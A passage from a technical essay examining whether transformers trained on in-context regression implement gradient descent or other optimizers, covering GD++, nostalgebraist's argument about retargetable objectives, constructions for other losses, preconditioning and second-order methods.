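*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* is a critique of this evidence by Blaine, who runs the interest group AI Safety Tokyo. Blaine accepts the one-layer result and considers the cosine similarity the best evidence for it, since matching losses and predictions are only suggestive. But the similarity is below 1 for plain gradient descent in the multi-layer networks and for the softmax layers, so Blaine concludes that those networks are not doing gradient descent. Blaine is also wary of GD++, because the researchers introduced it after plain gradient descent had failed to fit and it has extra parameters to tune.

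I would not go quite as far on the last point.

The five-layer fit needed ten tuned numbers, few compared with the number of weights in the network, and it also held on many problems outside the training range. A family of procedures so close to gradient descent describes the linear stacks reasonably well, but it describes the softmax layers less well, and even the best version falls short there.

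Blaine's more basic objection is that linear models can represent very few functions. For a fixed set of examples, one gradient step on a linear model and a linear attention layer both produce a linear map from the query input to the prediction. Once someone notices this, Blaine says, a linear layer that represents a gradient step is "almost a given".

When the query token's label slot starts at 0, the layer's answer is a sum over the examples of a value (some mix of $x_i$ and $y_i$) times a score that is linear in $x_q$. Terms with no label carry no information about the hidden coefficients $w$. Terms with two labels are the same for $w$ and $-w$, so they can't help tell the two apart. Only products of one label, its input and the query input are useful. The 10 entries of each input are interchangeable in this experiment, so the best layer treats them all alike, and training only has to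 set the learning rate.

In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), Ahn, Cheng and colleagues prove that the best possible weights for a single attention layer carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. *One Step of Gradient Descent Is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* proves that one step of gradient descent is optimal for a single linear attention layer trained on noisy regression data.

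The one-layer experiment is therefore strong evidence about what that layer computes, but it gives little evidence that training leads to gradient descent over other methods, because the layer had no better method available. The method is also not very powerful. With 10 examples and 10 coefficients, the best single step removes only about half of the squared error left by always predicting 0, whereas least squares removes all of it.

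Similarity scores are even harder to interpret in large models. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) reports that untrained language models, which can't learn in context, score about as high as trained ones on measures meant to detect gradient descent.

### Computing the answer directly

Networks with more parts do have a choice of method. For a line with an intercept and a single input, least squares has an exact formula. If $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the inputs and labels, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is the covariance of inputs and labels, the prediction for a query input $u$ is

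$$\hat{y}(u) = \bar{y} + \frac{C}{V}\,(u - \bar{x}).$$

For the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the averages are 1.5 and 3, $V$ is 0.25 and $C$ is 0.5. The prediction for $u = 3$ is $3 + 2 \times 1.5 = 6$, with no intermediate steps.

Linear attention can multiply and add, but this formula needs a division. Gradient descent avoids dividing by repeating small multiplications. Akyürek and colleagues had pointed out that layer normalization can divide, since it divides the numbers in a token by their standard deviation. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) used this to build a transformer with two layers, two heads and four numbers per token that approximates the formula.

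The first layer works out the averages and subtracts them from every token. The second layer computes $V$ and $C$ and arranges each token's four numbers as

$$(V,\; \epsilon,\; -\epsilon,\; -V),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a very small multiple of $C\,(x - \bar{x})$. Because $\epsilon$ is so small, the standard deviation of the four numbers is almost exactly $V/\sqrt{2}$. Normalization therefore divides $\epsilon$ by $V$, up to a constant, which produces the $C/V$ in the formula. This version needs a long prompt, because the query token gets mixed into the averages and only a large number of examples makes its effect negligible. Hagiwara's follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), removes the requirement by masking the query token.

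Each paper then trains a network of this size 10 times on prompts with 50 noisy examples. To check for the division, Hagiwara measures the correlation between $1/V$ and the reciprocal of the standard deviation in the second layer's normalization across 1,000 new prompts. The correlation exceeds 0.9 in two of the ten runs in each paper. In the follow-up, one of those two runs is the most accurate of the ten, with an average squared error of 0.000058. Gradient descent needs four steps and a well-chosen learning rate to do about as well (0.000061), and a single step leaves an error of at least 0.043. Hagiwara doubts that a network this small could carry out four steps.

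However, networks with the same architecture and the same kind of training data seem to reach similar answers in different ways. In the first paper, the most accurate network has a correlation of only 0.51, and Hagiwara infers that other solvers exist. In the follow-up, several runs with low correlations are nearly as accurate as the best.

Hagiwara's training also favoured the formula, because the networks learned from the least-squares answers instead of ordinary labels, and a penalty pushed unneeded weights towards zero. Hagiwara expects that larger networks, which have room for more steps, might use gradient descent. The papers also call it unclear whether training finds gradient descent. That is too sceptical about the single linear layer, where the weights match gradient descent, but fair for networks with normalization and several layers.

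A network that uses the formula solves the problem directly, which Vendrov wouldn't count as search. It computes the averages $V$ and $C$, which are needed to minimize squared error, and has no gradient that could be swapped for the gradient of a different loss. Yet reversing the labels in the prompt reverses its predictions, just as it does for gradient descent. A network's response to new examples therefore can't show whether it contains an optimizer.

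## The loss, fixed in the weights or chosen by the prompt

Changing the labels in the prompt changes a transformer's predictions whether or not it contains an optimizer. A more informative experiment would keep the examples fixed and ask for a different kind of fit, such as one that tolerates a single outlier label. The commenter nostalgebraist argued that the transformers of von Oswald and colleagues cannot respond to such a request, so it is empty to call them optimizers.

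### The argument

nostalgebraist starts by distinguishing two kinds of program. One kind takes a function as its input and works out that function's derivative. Software for training neural networks contains a program like this, so a researcher can write down a new loss and get its gradient without doing any calculus. The other kind computes one particular function, which happens to be the derivative of something. A program that doubles its input is an example, because $2x$ is the derivative of $x^2$. Nobody could get the derivative of $x^3$ out of it.

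nostalgebraist then groups the regression transformers with the doubling program. Their layers compute $\sum_i r_i x_i$, which is the downhill direction for squared error, but nothing in them would find the downhill direction for another loss. On this view, the transformers implement "gradient descent on squared error" only if the phrase names a single operation. They don't implement a general method that somebody has applied to squared error.

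Any program maximizes some function, since we can always choose a function that is highest for whatever the program does. For example, a program that always prints 7 perfectly optimizes a function that rewards printing 7. So nostalgebraist thinks that calling a program an optimizer is uninformative unless the program can adapt to a change of objective.

### Three losses, three answers

With $w = 2$, the model $y = wx$ fits the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ perfectly but is far off on a third example, $(1, -10)$. Three common losses treat this outlier differently. The L2 loss is the sum of the squared errors, the L1 loss is the sum of the absolute errors, and the L∞ loss is the largest absolute error. The table lists the scores of three candidate values of $w$ under each loss, with the lowest score for each loss in bold.

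| Candidate | L2 | L1 | L∞ | Prediction for a query of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0$ | **120** | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| $w = 2$ | 144 | **12** | 12 | 6 |
| $w = -2$ | 144 | 20 | **8** | −6 |

These are the best values of $w$ overall, not just among the three. The L1 fit ignores the outlier, while the L∞ fit gives up accuracy on the two good examples to cut the outlier's error from 12 to 8. So the same prompt has three correct answers, and a network can give the one its user wants only if something specifies which loss to use.

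The loss enters the gradient step at a single place. For any of these losses, a step has the form

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \sum_i \psi_i\, x_i ,$$

where the multiplier $\psi_i$ depends on the loss.

| Loss | Multiplier $\psi_i$ | Sum $\sum_i \psi_i x_i$ at $w = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (half the sum of squares) | the residual $r_i$ | $2 + 8 - 10 = 0$ |
| L1 | the sign of $r_i$ (+1 or −1) | $1 + 2 - 1 = 2$ |
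| L∞ | the sign of $r_i$ for the largest error, 0 for the others | $-1$ |

Starting from zero, gradient descent on L2 stays where it is, while L1 pushes $w$ up and L∞ pushes it down.

Adjusting labels instead of coefficients still works for all three losses, because it only requires the model to be linear, but the value vectors must hold different quantities. For L2 they hold the residual, which is already in the token. L1 requires the sign of the residual, which linear attention can't compute. Linear attention only multiplies and adds, so the output of any stack of linear layers is a polynomial in the labels. The sign function is bounded, and the only bounded polynomials are constants. A linear stack can therefore only approximate L1, and only over a limited range of residuals.

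A small nonlinear component solves most of this problem. The ReLU function, a standard ingredient of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. For a small width $\delta$,

$$\operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{r}{\delta} + 1\right) - \operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{r}{\delta} - 1\right) - 1$$

equals the sign of $r$ whenever $r$ is at least $\delta$ away from zero, and slopes from −1 to 1 in between. L∞ also needs a comparison between examples, which softmax attention can approximate by putting nearly all its weight on one token.

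Squared error is therefore a special case, and its fit with linear attention is partly a coincidence of the chosen problem. *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (2025) notes that the gradient step for any quadratic loss is affine (a linear map plus a constant). It predicts that any sufficiently expressive model trained on such a problem, including a full transformer, will end up with an affine update.

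### Testing the argument

The distinction between the two kinds of program is sound, but it is a matter of degree. Even the software that differentiates new losses only accepts functions written in its own language. And the regression layers do accept a range of functions. Half the squared error of a prompt is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_i x_i^2\Big) w^2 - \Big(\sum_i x_i y_i\Big) w + \text{constant},$$

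which is $2.5w^2 - 10w + 10$ for the first two examples and $3w^2 + 60$ for all three. As a function of $w$, the loss changes whenever the examples do, and the layer finds the gradient of each version. It is a program that differentiates any function from a narrow class, the upward-opening parabolas with a smallest value of zero or more that a set of examples can produce. nostalgebraist's complaint is best read as saying that this class is too narrow to count.

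A user could even get the L1 answer from an accurate L2 network by reweighting the examples. Multiplying an example's input and label by $\sqrt{c}$ multiplies its squared error by $c$, so if $c = 1/|r|$, the squared error $r^2$ becomes $|r|$. The user would start from $w = 0$, compute $c$ for each example, get a new fit from the network, and repeat. On the three examples, the fits are 1.25, 1.74 and 1.91, approaching 2. But the network only solves a least-squares problem each time, and the user does the part specific to L1, so this supports nostalgebraist's description of what the network contains.

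That description is clearly right for the linear layers, which can't represent the other gradients exactly. The architecture doesn't determine whether it is right for transformers with softmax or ReLU components. They could represent other losses, but the training in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments didn't require them to learn any.

Calling a system an optimizer can be informative even when nobody can change its objective. When von Oswald and colleagues ran their trained layer 50 times in a row at a reduced step size, the squared error kept falling. One could have predicted this by assuming that the layer reduces squared error, but not by assuming only that it maximizes some function.

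Hubinger and colleagues' definition raises a separate difficulty because it requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. The layers hold residuals, but none squares and sums them, so the network computes the gradient of the loss but not its value. Their definition leaves open whether the gradient is enough.

nostalgebraist also drew a consequence for larger models. If a language model works out from its context what objective to pursue, a layer with squared error built in can't explain how it does so. The regression results are relevant if the model instead takes gradient steps on one fixed objective, such as its error in predicting the next word.

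### How much may change

*Paper*'s author agreed that it makes sense to think of an optimizer as a retargetable search, and added nostalgebraist's objection to the forum post. But the author was unsure whether a circuit that could switch between L1, L2 and L∞ would qualify, and how much of it could change before it became a different one.

In the update rule above, only the multiplier $\psi_i$ differs between the losses, while the dot products between inputs, the sum over examples and the stack of layers stay the same. A network could therefore compute all three multipliers and combine them using three switches, which a token in the prompt might set. This circuit would be retargetable if that means that changing a small part of a system gives it a different goal.

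However, the circuit could minimize only three losses. Each multiplier would be a fixed formula in the weights, so the circuit would amount to three of nostalgebraist's hard-coded programs sharing most of their parts. A user could not make it minimize the fourth power of the errors.

The shared parts also don't suit every loss equally well. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent on L2 converges smoothly on the three examples because its steps shrink with the gradient. The L1 steps don't shrink. Each step adds 0.2 just below $w = 2$ and subtracts 0.4 just above it, so $w$ ends up cycling through 1.7, 1.9 and 2.1. The prediction for a query of 3 then varies between 5.1 and 6.3, depending on the number of layers. Fixing this requires a learning rate that shrinks from layer to layer. Rohin Shah's objection to the retargeting proposal, that a new goal needs new heuristics, applies here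 on a very small scale.

### Building transformers for other losses

nostalgebraist guessed that someone could build layers for L1, and that these would have a different derivative hard-coded. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, proved something close to this for a large class of losses.

In their construction, every token carries a copy of the current coefficients $w$ next to its own input and label, unlike the earlier construction, where $w$ appears nowhere. They also replace the softmax with a ReLU. One attention head gives example $i$ the score

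$$\operatorname{ReLU}\big(a\,(w \cdot x_i) + b\,y_i + c\big)$$

and multiplies it by the input $x_i$, up to a constant. Each head contributes one bent line, and several heads with different values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ add up to an approximation of the loss's derivative. Squared error needs only two heads, because the derivative $w \cdot x_i - y_i$ is exactly $\operatorname{ReLU}(w \cdot x_i - y_i) - \operatorname{ReLU}(y_i - w \cdot x_i)$. Other smooth losses have curved derivatives, which take more bent lines. For logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no labels, the bound on the number of heads grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. Ten times the accuracy would need about a hundred times as many heads.

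The theorem covers convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, where any local minimum is also a global one) whose derivatives a sum of ReLUs can approximate closely. It excludes L1, because L1's derivative jumps from −1 to 1, but it covers a version of L1 with a rounded corner, whose derivative is the sloping function given earlier. A sharper corner requires a smaller learning rate, and therefore more layers.

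Bai and colleagues also handle objectives that add a penalty on the coefficients to the squared error. Ridge regression minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared coefficients and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty pulls them towards zero. For the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ the solution is $w = 5/(2.5 + \lambda)$, which is 2 without a penalty and 1 when $\lambda = 2.5$. Their ridge construction needs at most three heads per layer.

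Lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients instead, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Gradient descent for Lasso alternates an ordinary step on the squared error with "soft-thresholding", which moves every coefficient a fixed distance $t$ towards zero and stops at zero:

$$S_t(u) = \operatorname{sign}(u)\,\max(|u| - t,\, 0).$$

Attention can do the ordinary step, and a small ReLU network inside the layer can do the thresholding. *Transformers with Signatures* (2026) builds a transformer for Lasso this way, with one layer per step and a final layer that reads out the prediction.

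Bai and colleagues prove that for every loss in their class there is a transformer that minimizes it, but not that a single transformer can minimize whichever of these losses the prompt supplies. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ that encode the loss are weights, as is $\lambda$ in the ridge and Lasso constructions. So the theorems greatly expand what can be built into a transformer, but they don't refute nostalgebraist's point.

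### Choosing from a stored menu

Bai and colleagues also show that one transformer can behave as if it used different objectives on different prompts. They trained a network on regression problems with 20 coefficients and label noise with a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. Ridge regression is the best method at both noise levels, but the best penalty depends on the noise, and equals $\lambda = d\sigma^2/n$ for $d$ coefficients, $n$ examples and noise standard deviation $\sigma$. With 20 examples, the best penalty is 0.01 for the low noise and 0.25 for the high noise.

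Although the prompts did not state the noise level, the trained network came close to the best possible error on both kinds of prompt and did better than ridge regression with any single fixed $\lambda$. Networks trained on only one noise level were nearly optimal at that level and worse at the other.

The same pattern appeared with a mixture of regression and classification problems. With 40 examples, the network trained on the mixture matched least squares when the labels were continuous and logistic regression when they took only two values. Networks trained on one of the two tasks did worse on the other. The mixture result is more relevant here because logistic regression and least squares use different losses.

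Bai and colleagues construct two mechanisms that explain how this is possible. In the first, a single attention layer with six heads can test whether every label in the prompt is 0 or 1, and later layers can use the result to produce either a logistic or a least-squares prediction. In the second, the network fits several candidate functions to some of the examples and measures each candidate's loss on the rest. Three layers are then enough to output a blend of the candidates with the lowest or near-lowest loss.

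This second mechanism fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer better than the gradient-descent layers do, because it explicitly scores a set of candidates and selects among them by score. But the scoring rule, which is plain squared error for the ridge example, is fixed in the weights, so the prompt can't change the objective even though it is represented explicitly.

These results look more like algorithm selection than a free choice of goal. In the ridge construction, the penalties $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ are built in, and the number of heads grows in proportion to $K$. A general procedure that read $\lambda$ from the prompt wouldn't need extra heads for each additional penalty.

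The examples also determine the choice. A network of this kind gives one answer to the prompt $(1, 2)$, $(2, 4)$, $(1, -10)$, and a user who would prefer the L1 answer cannot ask for it. In training, each kind of prompt had only one right answer. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) defines the setup this way, with a model trained "under loss $\ell$" and a prompt that contains only example pairs and a query.

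The training loss, which measures the error in the network's answer to the query, can differ from the in-context loss, which the network's procedure lowers on the examples. The best in-context loss depends heavily on the noise. If the coefficients and the noise are normally distributed, the query's label given the examples is too, so its mean equals its median. Ridge regression computes this value, which is the best answer whether the training loss is squared or absolute error. If the labels are sometimes wildly wrong, the best procedure gives outliers less weight, even when the training loss is still squared error. So a network that switched in-context losses as the noise changed would still be minimizing the same training loss.

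The experiments by Bai and colleagues don't prove that the network chooses from a fixed set of ridge penalties, because the evidence is its accuracy and they leave its internal workings for future research. In their theory, when there are several possible noise levels, the best predictor is a mixture of ridge regressions whose proportions depend on the examples in a complicated way. A trained network might therefore blend smoothly between penalties it never saw in isolation. This would make it more flexible than choosing from a fixed set would, but only in how strongly it penalizes large coefficients.

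### Logistic regression with a softmax layer

Bai and colleagues' constructions replace the softmax that practical transformers use. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) keep the softmax and find that it already contains a loss.

They consider examples whose labels are $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which side of a hidden boundary the input lies. The network has to output coefficients $w$ such that $w \cdot x$ has the same sign as the label. The quantity $m_i = y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)$, the margin, is positive when example $i$ is on the correct side. Their loss is the average of $e^{-m_i}$, which is large for examples on the wrong side and close to 0 for those well inside the right one. (This is the exponential loss. They follow a convention that files it under logistic regression because the two losses behave alike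 for large margins.)

The gradient of this loss, divided by the loss itself, is

$$\frac{\nabla L(w)}{L(w)} = -\sum_i \frac{e^{-m_i}}{\sum_j e^{-m_j}}\; y_i x_i .$$

A softmax over the scores $-m_i$ produces exactly these fractions. Two examples with margins of 0 and 2 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the step mostly corrects the first, which is closer to being wrong. One softmax layer with one head therefore takes one exact step of normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the loss, whereas Bai and colleagues' method needs many heads to approximate a step on the logistic loss.

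Zhang and Cao also prove that training finds such a layer, under certain conditions on the learning rates, the number of examples and the spread of the inputs. They train the layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$, but it learns the normalized version instead. Its step size is close to $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the training inputs. For $\sigma = 1$, this is about $1.65\alpha$, which makes up for the division by a loss that is typically about 1.65.

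They take this as a sign that transformers may discover algorithms other than the ones they learn from. But a softmax layer always outputs a weighted average, so it couldn't implement ordinary gradient descent, much as the single linear layer could do no better than a gradient step. The teacher's loss and the learned loss are the same. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) reports a similar result for transformers that write out intermediate steps. The trained model arrived at the heavy-ball method without ever seeing it. This method speeds up gradient descent by adding part of the previous step to each new one. Here too, the algorithm is new, but the objective is the one prescribed in training.

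In Zhang and Cao's setting, each prompt has a new hidden boundary and new examples, and the user can run the layer any number of times. Their guarantee for a layer trained on normally distributed inputs also covers a wide family of other input distributions, including uniform and Laplace ones. But the loss is always exponential, because it comes from the softmax. Multiplying the scores by a constant doesn't change this, since it has the same effect as rescaling the inputs and the learning rate.

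Zhang and Cao prove that with more layers, the direction of $w$ approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. Earlier work showed that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the same direction. An observer who saw only a deep network's answers therefore could not tell the two losses apart, just as they could not tell squared from absolute error in noiseless regression.

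### Putting the objective in the prompt

Tire, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Transformers for Quadratic Programming and Decision Making*, come closest to a transformer that receives its objective as an input. A quadratic program asks for the list of numbers $w$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^\top A w + b^\top w \quad \text{subject to} \quad C w \le d .$$

The matrix $A$ and the list $b$ define the objective, while $C$ and $d$ define the constraints. (The symbol $^\top$ turns a column into a row, so that the products are single numbers.) An investor might use $A$ for the risks of different assets, $b$ for their expected returns and the constraints for limits on trading. The prompt contains one token for each row of $A$ and $C$, and one token each for $b$, $d$ and a starting point, with no examples to learn from.

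Tire and colleagues first show by construction that linear attention can run gradient descent on the version without constraints. Attention takes the dot product of $w$ with every row of $A$ and combines the results into $Aw$. Another token contributes $b$, so the layer can take the step $w \leftarrow w - \gamma(Aw + b)$. Regression with squared error is the special case in which $A$ and $b$ come from the examples. For the three examples above, $A = 6$ and $b = 0$.

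Only part of the objective comes from the prompt, though. When Tire and colleagues add a Lasso-style penalty of strength $\lambda$, a ReLU network applies soft-thresholding, and the threshold $\gamma\lambda$ is one of its weights. A user can put a new $A$ and $b$ in the prompt, but changing $\lambda$ requires new weights. The step size $\gamma$ is also in the weights, and the steps diverge if $A$ is too large for it.

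They then trained ordinary networks to map the tokens of a constrained problem directly to its solution, using 50,000 random problems with five unknowns and three constraints. On new problems, the best network with linear attention reached an $R^2$ of 0.974 and the best one with softmax reached 0.935. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true solutions that the predictions account for, so 0.974 leaves a typical error of about a sixth of the solutions' spread. A feed-forward network of similar size reached 0.67. Accuracy fell as the problems grew, and with 20 unknowns and eight constraints the best results were 0.85 for linear attention and 0.52 for softmax.

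The networks also remained fairly accurate when the problems changed. Without retraining them, Tire and colleagues raised the condition number of $A$, which measures how much more steeply the objective rises in some directions than in others. In the hardest range they tried, $R^2$ fell to 0.952 for linear attention and 0.888 for softmax.

It isn't clear that these networks run gradient descent. Tire and colleagues recovered weights close to the hand-written ones from a random start, but in that experiment they trained the layer on single gradient steps and supplied the correct intermediate result $Aw + b$. The networks that solve whole problems were less constrained, and their accuracy is weak evidence of their method.

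The method matters less for the question of who sets the objective. These networks return reasonable solutions for goals that training never included. Without constraints, reversing the sign of $b$ also reverses the sign of the best $w$, with no change to the network's weights. This is retargeting, but over a much smaller class of goals than general-purpose search requires. Every goal is a convex quadratic function with linear constraints. The user chooses where the function's minimum lies, how steeply it rises and what the constraints are, and the weights determine the rest.

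The class also includes both other losses from the three-example problem. For L∞, the unknowns are $w$ and a number $t$, and the program minimizes $t$ subject to $t$ being at least as large as every error. For L1, each example has its own $t_i$, and the program minimizes their sum. Each version needs six constraints, two per example, and has $A = 0$. A transformer that could solve such programs in general would therefore answer 6 or −6 for the same three examples, depending on which loss the prompt specified.

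The problems that Tire and colleagues used for training don't include these cases. They always drew an $A$ that makes the objective curve upwards in every direction, so the networks never saw $A = 0$. They also drew the limits $d$ between 1 and 2, so setting every unknown to zero always satisfies the constraints. In the L∞ program it doesn't, because $w = 0$ leaves an error of 10 and $t$ would have to be at least 10. No published study appears to have tested a transformer on losses rewritten in this way, or to have named the loss in the prompt and then tested losses absent from training.

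## The preconditioner, a correction tuned to the training inputs

A learning rate stored in the weights suits only inputs of about the size it was tuned for, because tripling the size of the inputs makes a gradient step nine times as large. A preconditioner does the same job more precisely, and a network can compute one from the prompt or use one fixed during training. This difference largely determines how well the network handles unfamiliar inputs.

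### What a preconditioner corrects

Suppose each input has two uncorrelated entries, with mean squares of 100 and 1. When gradient descent minimizes half the mean squared error, the first coefficient diverges if the learning rate exceeds 0.02, but below that limit the second coefficient barely moves at each step. The best learning rate removes about 2% of the remaining error in each coefficient per step, so reducing the error to a thousandth of its initial size takes about 345 steps.

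Preconditioned gradient descent replaces the learning rate with a matrix $P$:

$$w \leftarrow w + P\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i x_i .$$

If $P$ has 1/100 and 1 on its diagonal, both coefficients arrive in a single step. In general the ideal choice is the inverse of

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top ,$$

the matrix that records the spread of each entry and the correlations between them. One step from $w = 0$ with $P = C^{-1}$ gives exactly the least-squares answer.

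But $C$ depends on the examples in the prompt, and linear attention can't divide, so a single linear layer can't invert it. The layer can only store a matrix $P$ that suited its training inputs. Its key and query matrices can encode $P$, which changes the score between an example and the query from $x_i \cdot x_q$ to $x_i \cdot P x_q$.

### What a single layer converges to

Ahn and colleagues showed that the best weights for one linear layer carry out a preconditioned step. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that training actually reaches such weights. Their training prompts contain $N$ noiseless examples, with inputs from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$ (the long-run value of $C$). They analyse training in infinitely small steps, on the error averaged over all possible prompts. The training loss isn't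 bowl-shaped in the weights, so training could get stuck in principle, but from a suitable starting point it reaches the lowest possible loss. Given a new prompt with $M$ examples, the trained layer then predicts

$$\hat{y} = x_q \cdot \Gamma^{-1} b, \qquad b = \frac{y_1 x_1 + \dots + y_M x_M}{M}, \qquad \Gamma = \Lambda + \frac{\Lambda + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\, I}{N},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the mean squares of the input entries and $I$ is the identity matrix. The prompt supplies $b$ and the weights supply $\Gamma^{-1}$. For long training prompts $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$, so the layer has stored the inverse covariance of its training inputs.

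The extra term in $\Gamma$ shrinks the step, because a short prompt gives only a rough estimate of the function. The amount of shrinkage is also fixed in training. If the inputs have 20 entries with mean square 1 and the training prompts have 40 examples, $\Gamma$ is 1.525 times the identity. On a prompt with unlimited examples, which would determine $w$ exactly, the layer still predicts as if the coefficients were $w/1.525$, or about $0.66w$.

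The formula also implies that the layer still works after certain changes. The coefficients $w$ affect the prediction only through the labels, so the same $\Gamma$ suits any $w$, however large. If the labels are noisy or come from a nonlinear function, the prediction approaches that of the best linear fit, provided the training and test prompts are long enough. In a long prompt, an unusual query input does no harm either, because the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ is close to $\Lambda$, which cancels $\Gamma^{-1}$ and leaves $w \cdot x_q$ for any $x_q$.

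This cancellation fails under covariate shift, a change in the input distribution while the task stays the same. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, their mean square in training was 1, and the prompts are long. Then $\Gamma = 1$, and the layer's estimate of the coefficient is the average of $y_i x_i$. Since $y_i = w x_i$, this average is $w$ times the mean square of the inputs in the prompt. Least squares divides the average by that mean square, which gives $w$.

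| Inputs in the prompt | Mean square | Layer's estimate | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1 | $w$ | $w$ |
| Three times as large | 9 | $9w$ | $w$ |
| A third as large | 1/9 | $w/9$ | $w$ |

With tripled inputs, the squared error is 64 times that of always answering 0. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett conclude that the trained layer can resemble least squares in some settings without implementing it. The routine can fit a wide range of linear functions, but only on a narrow range of inputs.

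### Varied inputs in training

The layer still fails even when it is trained on many input distributions. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett also analyse this case, giving each training prompt its own randomly drawn covariance matrix. Training again reaches the best weights available to the layer.

The one-dimensional case shows why. On a prompt whose inputs have mean square $m$, a layer with the stored correction $c$ estimates the coefficient as $c\,m\,w$. The right correction is $1/m$, which differs from prompt to prompt, but the layer has only one $c$. With long prompts, the value that minimizes the training error is

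$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m^2]}{\mathbb{E}[m^3]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over training prompts. In their example $m$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, which gives $c = 2/6 = 1/3$. The estimate is correct only when $m$ happens to be 3, and on average it is $w/3$. Even with unlimited examples, this compromise leaves a third of the squared error that always answering 0 would leave. More varied data can't help, because the layer has nowhere to put a correction that changes with the prompt.

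A larger network isn't limited in this way. The same researchers trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an early large language model with many layers, softmax and normalization, on problems with 20 coefficients. They trained some on one fixed covariance and others on a new random covariance in each prompt. The fixed-covariance networks handled random covariances of ordinary size but failed when the variance was four or nine times larger. The networks trained on random covariances did better at these larger variances, but still did worse than least squares at nine times the variance, which corresponds to tripling the inputs.

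These networks also had much higher error on prompts longer than those they were trained on. This is probably because GPT-2 learns a separate embedding for each position, and training never adjusted the embeddings for the later positions.

### GD++, a correction built from the prompt

A stack of linear layers can go beyond a stored preconditioner, because one layer can prepare the inputs for the next. This is what happens in GD++, the variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues matched to their deeper networks. Besides adjusting the labels, each layer changes every input, including the query input, by

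$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j = x_j - \gamma \sum_i x_i\, (x_i \cdot x_j),$$

where $X$ holds the example inputs as its columns and $\gamma$ is a small number. The sum uses the same dot products as the label update, so linear attention can compute it at the same time.

The change shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they spread most. Suppose $XX^\top$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.1$. The layer multiplies the first entry of each input by 0.6 and the second by 0.9, so the diagonal entries become 1.44 and 0.81. A gradient step at the best learning rate leaves 60% of the error in each direction with the original inputs and 28% with the changed inputs.

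The objection that GD++ was fitted after the fact is strongest for the five-layer network, where GD++ has ten tuned numbers. But the researchers also tested a network that applies the same layer twice, for which GD++ has only one more number to tune than plain gradient descent. The trained network did better than two steps of plain gradient descent and agreed almost perfectly with GD++, including on problems outside the training range. Averaging its weights with the hand-built GD++ weights also produced a working network.

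GD++ appears in networks with two or more layers but not in one-layer networks, because a layer's change to the inputs only affects the dot products in later layers. A single layer therefore gains nothing from the change.

GD++ is less narrow than a stored preconditioner because it computes $XX^\top$ from the prompt, but $\gamma$ is still fixed in the weights. If the inputs in the example above are three times as large, the diagonal entries are 36 and 9. The same $\gamma$ turns them into about 243 and 0.09, which raises the ratio between them from 4 to roughly 2,700.

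### Second-order methods in deeper networks

Second-order methods use the curvature of the loss (how quickly the gradient changes) as well as the gradient. For squared error the curvature is the matrix $C$, so a second-order method in effect computes its preconditioner from the examples. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that larger transformers do something similar.

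Their main point of comparison is an iterative form of Newton's method, which finds the inverse of a matrix $S$ without dividing. Here $S = XX^\top$, which is $n$ times $C$. The method starts from a guess $M$ and repeats

$$M \leftarrow 2M - M S M .$$

For the earlier examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, $S$ is the single number $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, and the estimate of the coefficient is $M$ times $\sum_i x_i y_i = 10$. A first guess of $M = 0.1$ gives an estimate of 1. Three iterations give 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992, close to the correct value of 2. Each iteration squares the relative error, which goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 halves the error at each step and needs eight steps to reach 1.992.

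Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer network in the same way as Garg and colleagues. They then froze it and trained a new output stage for each layer to see how well the network could predict from that point. They compared the errors of these predictions with those of Newton's method and gradient descent after various numbers of steps. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match this progress grew exponentially, and some single layers matched hundreds of steps. The predictions from the last few layers were close to least squares.

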